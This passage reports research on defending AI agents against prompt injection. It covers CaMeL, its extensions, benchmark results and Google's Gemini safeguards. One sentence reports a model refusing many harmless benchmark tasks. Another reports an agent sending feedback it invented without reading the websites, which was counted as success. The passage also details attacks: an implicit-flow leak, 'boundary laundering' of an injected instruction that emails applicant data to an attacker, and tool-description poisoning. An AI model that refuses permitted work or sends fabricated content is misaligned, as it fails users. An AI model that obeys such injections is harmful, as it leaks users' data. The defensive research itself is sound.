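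*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes varying the checks by risk. Moving a file within the user's own workspace would need a quick confirmation if it involved any untrusted values, while sending an email or transferring money would need stronger approval. This would mean fewer questions, but someone would still have to decide which actions belong in each group. In the example about Bob, the agent would still have to stop before sending the document.

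### Proofs and checks before the plan runs

CaMeL's authors did not prove mathematically that its tracking is sound, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it fails. Their main example uses a known weakness in systems that track information only as a program runs. It can be written as follows:

```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
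    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes `rich`. CaMeL updates a variable's capabilities only when the program assigns it a value, so it still treats `rich` as public and lets the email go out, even though the variable's value now reveals something about the balance. An attacker cannot write this program, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, so the leak would happen only if the planner happened to produce a plan with this structure. Still, the example shows that the tracking can miss a secret that a policy is supposed to protect.

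Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to rule out such errors. Every value has a label for trust and secrecy, and every operation passes the labels on. The language also blocks a program from changing public information inside a branch that depends on a secret.

They proved a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in information that an observer is not allowed to see, then what the observer sees should not reveal the difference. Language models are random and some runs never finish, so the exact statement compares probabilities. If $x$ and $x'$ look the same to observer $m$, and $D_m$ gives the probability of each result that $m$ can see, then

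$$\exists\,\omega:\quad D_m(x)\le\omega,\quad D_m(x')\le\omega,\quad \sum_r\omega(r)\le 1$$

Here $\omega$ assigns a number to each possible result $r$. If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If some runs don't finish, the observer may learn something from that, but the two sets can differ by at most the average chance that a run fails to finish. The researchers checked the proof by computer, and it covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

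A useful agent sometimes has to act on untrusted information, so the language includes a command, `endorse`, to treat a value as trusted. For example, an agent might endorse the category of an incoming email if only a few categories are possible. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value cannot leak secrets, but it can let an attacker influence what the agent does. In their tests, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both involved a file with false payment instructions that the plan had endorsed.

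Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. CaMeL checks each tool call when it is about to happen, so it may do much of a task before discovering that a later step breaks a rule. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path the plan could take, then uses a model checker, software that searches such a diagram for violations, to test rules like this one:

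$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". A plan that takes Bob's address from untrusted messages and then writes to him breaks this rule. CaMeLoT gives the planner the path that led to the violation and prompts it for a new plan.

CaMeLoT can also check rules about the order of events, which CaMeL's separate checks cannot easily express. In a test based on computer security work, the rules required approval before a machine was disconnected from the network, and required every incident report to be resolved or escalated. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the result shows that CaMeLoT adds an ability, not that CaMeL fails in general.

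Checking in advance also has limits. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, but the other six depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. CaMeLoT also treats any value whose status is uncertain as untrusted, which can block safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore keep CaMeL's checks in place while the plan runs.

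## Where the two approaches part, and what the evidence shows

DeepMind recommends combining adversarial training with system-level defences, and a developer can run a model trained this way inside CaMeL. The two lines of research still differ on how far a developer can rely on a model that resists most attacks, and on how much usefulness to give up for a defence that does not depend on the model.

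### How much is partial resistance worth?

Google says it aims to make attacks harder to carry out. It argues that its hardened model and the safeguards around it push attackers towards methods that are easier to identify or need more resources. SecurityWeek, reporting on the Gemini research, called making attacks harder the realistic purpose of cybersecurity. Willison, who objects that blocking 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade, assumes that an attacker will keep trying until something works.

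Which view fits better depends partly on the attack. Suppose an attacker sends one trigger to $N$ people. It works with probability $p$, each theft is worth $V$, finding the trigger costs $K$, and each message costs $c$. The attack pays when

$$NpV > K + Nc$$

Between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, TAP's success rate in the email scenario fell from 99.8 to 53.6 percent. If those rates held for 10,000 people whose agents read the email, the attack would succeed against about 5,360 of them instead of 9,980. That would greatly reduce the harm but do little to deter attackers, since email is nearly free and a good trigger for Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to find. An attacker pursuing a single victim can also send different triggers until one succeeds, so the lower rate mainly delays them.

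In DeepMind's results, the attacks that still succeeded were mostly fluent text. Beam Search attacks, which use random tokens that a filter can flag, mostly stopped working. These results give little support to the idea that the remaining attacks are easier to spot.

Evidence from other defences also favours caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. Developers also cannot count on users to notice an attack. In the public competition that tested 13 models, attackers had to hijack an agent without alerting its user, and Dziemian (2026) reports that they succeeded against every model.

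The best argument for making models even partly resistant to prompt injection is that system-level defences leave some decisions to them. For example, when CaMeL's quarantined model writes a summary or picks a document, the outcome depends on how well that model resists the injection.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Gemini's resistance to prompt injection has improved since 2025, because DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable attack success rates for Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives automated safety results for harmful content, tone and unjustified refusals, and lists jailbreaks among the model's main risks. The adversarial robustness chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also deals with jailbreaks, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological misuse. A model's resistance to a user who wants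 dangerous information is weak evidence of its resistance to instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Gavish wrote in April 2026 that hardening had made Gemini significantly better at disregarding injected instructions, but gave no figures.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness and speed

CaMeL's designers first tested it on AgentDojo. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, it was much more secure there than spotlighting, limiting the available tools, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Their own tests, with newer models and several agents working together, found a larger loss.

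The researchers used AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent divides industrial maintenance questions among four specialist agents. A language model judges whether each task succeeded. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, for instance because the data did not exist, leaving 112. The table shows the share of these tasks completed with no attack present. Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's model, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

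| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | −21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | −20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | −43.8 |

CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models, though they note exceptions. The 13.4-point average combines two very different results, and Fable 5 lost more than either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of roughly six to nine points, so five models are too few to establish how quickly the loss will shrink as models improve.

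Most failures came from having to plan before seeing any data, since a CaMeL agent cannot add a tool call in response to unexpected results. In several tasks, a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The coordinating agent had written its program in advance and continued without detecting the substitution.

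Another drawback of CaMeL is that it needs fuller tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that writing them is modest work, done once for each set of tools, and that the original CaMeL tests required it too. The work is easier when a company controls its own tools than when an agent has to use unfamiliar ones.

CaMeL can also be slow. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran it on 200 AgentDojo cases using Alibaba's Qwen3-max model. An undefended agent took 6.31 seconds on average, while CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, 12.95 times as long. They attribute the delay to repeated calls to the model while it generates code and the interpreter runs it. Their own system, ToolFence, took 10.3 seconds, 1.63 times the undefended average. They had an interest in showing that their system was faster, and the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

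The same work gives another measure of the loss in usefulness. With Qwen3-max, CaMeL reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 66.3 to 43.1 percent. No attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo, but some did on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Main form of attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | Instructions in tool results or the agent's memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
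| AgentLAB | Instructions spread across several records in a long task | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in the descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the MCPTox result does not contradict it. The result does show that the assumption matters when an agent uses tools written by strangers.

ToolFence drops CaMeL's fixed plan for more flexibility. An isolated model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and where sensitive values, such as a payment recipient, may come from. Ordinary software checks every call against those rules. If the agent needs a tool that the rules omit, a separate model decides whether the request justifies adding it.

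Li and colleagues tested this feature by switching it off on ASB with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With permissions fixed, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, while attack success barely changed, from 5.1 to 4.8 percent. When the researchers instead removed the checks on where values came from, attack success rose to 24.0 percent. In the flexible design, however, an attacker who spreads instructions across several records can make a harmful step look necessary, and the reviewing model may then approve too much.

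### When agents call other agents

CaMeL's single-agent guarantee is hard to extend to many newer systems, in which a coordinating agent splits a request among specialist agents and calls each one like a tool. Each specialist treats the coordinator as its user and trusts the message it receives.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent could read the applicant database, another could send messages, and the third coordinated them. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

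The database agent retrieved the records, and neither its planner nor the coordinator's saw them. Both agents followed the plans they would have followed without the attack. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary, including the injected instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the message as a trusted request and added an email to its plan. The applicants' details went to Julie and to the attacker.

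The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that the problem is general. Their proof assumes that agents are flexible enough for some request to make them use one tool's output in a call to another tool or agent. Under that assumption, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool can break the control-flow guarantee:

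- If the agent with the untrusted tool has an agent below it, it can put the tool's output into that agent's instructions.
- If it has an agent above it, it can return the output, and the agent above can include it in the next instruction it sends back.

Protecting each agent separately still blocks some attacks. Another test used an injection in public data to try to make a database agent read a private database. With CaMeL on each agent, the attack failed in all five trials because it would have worked only if the database agent had added a step to its own plan.

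The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data when one agent calls another. A simplified version of the coordinator's call changes like this:

```python
# CaMeL on each agent separately
messaging_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie: {summary}")

# Multi-CaMeL
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the supplied summary to Julie.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The receiving planner receives only `message`. Its program can use `summary` when it runs, but the contents are never passed to the planner. The interpreter rejects any call in which `message` depends on a tool's output, so the protection does not rely on the coordinating model following the rule. Capabilities travel with the variables, so security policies can apply across the whole system.

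To test the fix, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran each model on 949 cases with injections. They measured usefulness on 97 tasks without injections.

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
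| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every successful attack used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped all of these attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.0 percent of the time even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues do not conclude that the model is immune. The benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, and other researchers have used stronger ones to break every leading model they tested.

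The researchers ran these tests with no security policies switched on, so the results cover only control flow. They do not show how well the system would stop an attacker from changing the recipient of an expected payment, or how much less useful it would become when policies block legitimate calls or interrupt the user.

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by an average of only 3.2 points more than protecting each agent separately. The table above shows a larger extra drop of about 8.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.5. Fable 5's scores are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the tasks it did not refuse, its success rate fell from 91.1 to 84.4 percent under both versions of CaMeL.

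Some completed tasks also look less useful on inspection. In one example, a user asked the agent to send two people feedback based on their websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's planner could not read the sites, so it wrote the feedback into its program in advance, including the phrase "very impressed with the clean design". The agent sent these messages, and Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as completing the task and defeating the injection.

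The repair applies to hierarchies where each agent has only one agent above it. Agents that share memory or message one another freely would need further rules. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, so its check on `message` could miss some indirect influence from untrusted data.

### What Google uses in its products

Google protects Gemini in Workspace, its suite of office applications, with several safeguards in addition to adversarial training. In June 2025, Google described five:

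- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove the affected content before Gemini answers.
- Added instructions remind the model to follow the user's request and ignore commands in the content.
- Software refuses to display images from external addresses, which attackers can use to carry data out, and removes suspicious links.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
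- Notifications tell users when Google has blocked an attack.

The classifiers and reminders rely on models, while the image rule is ordinary software that works even if an attack fools a model. But the image rule closes only one route for stealing data. Unlike CaMeL, it does not track private information through a whole task.

In a 2026 account, Gavish gives more weight to fast repairs. A central policy engine controls confirmations, link checks and rules about which tools an agent may use in sequence, and Google can change these settings faster than it can retrain a model. Staff catalogue new attacks from their own tests, outside researchers and public reports, then generate variations to retrain the classifiers and harden Gemini. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve and move on from.

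Google does not appear to have announced a product that runs CaMeL itself. The closest known link is the User Alignment Critic, a component of the Chrome browser. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the CaMeL research and the Dual LLM pattern partly inspired it. Berschadski (2026) repeats the connection to CaMeL in *Future Mode Part 2*.

Unlike CaMeL's planning model, Chrome's reads web pages and chooses each action as it goes, so an injection can reach it. Before Chrome carries out an action, the critic, a separate Gemini model, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives information about the proposed action but not the unfiltered page, much like the user instruction classifier in DeepMind's tests. Checking each action this way lets the agent adapt to what it finds, but the decision to block an attack again depends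 on a model's judgement.

Other parts of Chrome's design set firmer limits. For each task, a separate gating function that does not see untrusted pages decides which websites are relevant. The full design distinguishes sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, so a hijacked agent could not freely carry data from one logged-in account to another. Parker says Chrome initially launched a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may act. Software also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could contain private information. The agent asks the user before visiting sensitive sites such as banks, and is designed to pause before making purchases or sending messages.

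Researchers have found weaknesses in Google's products despite such safeguards. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three vulnerabilities in the Gemini suite, all since fixed. Two let attackers inject instructions, one through the data used to personalise searches and the other through logs that Gemini Cloud Assist reads. The third let them use Gemini's browsing tool to extract a user's saved information and location. The first two show that an injection can arrive through records that few users would expect to contain a stranger's text.

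Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who set out the design patterns for secure agents, recommend starting with a product that can do only what its job requires. In their strictest pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. This could suit a customer service agent that looks up orders, but not one that has to read an email and decide how to reply. Their less restrictive patterns, which include the Dual LLM design, allow more kinds of work, but an attacker can still manipulate some values.

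Google is selling the kind of general assistant that those patterns restrict most. A Chrome agent must work on websites its developers have never seen. Foerster and colleagues also found that fixed plans for computer use needed about ten times as many branches as plans for AgentDojo tasks. These difficulties may explain why Chrome checks actions one at a time. For narrower jobs, such as paying invoices from approved suppliers, a developer can list the permitted actions and recipients in advance, and the loss of flexibility matters much less.
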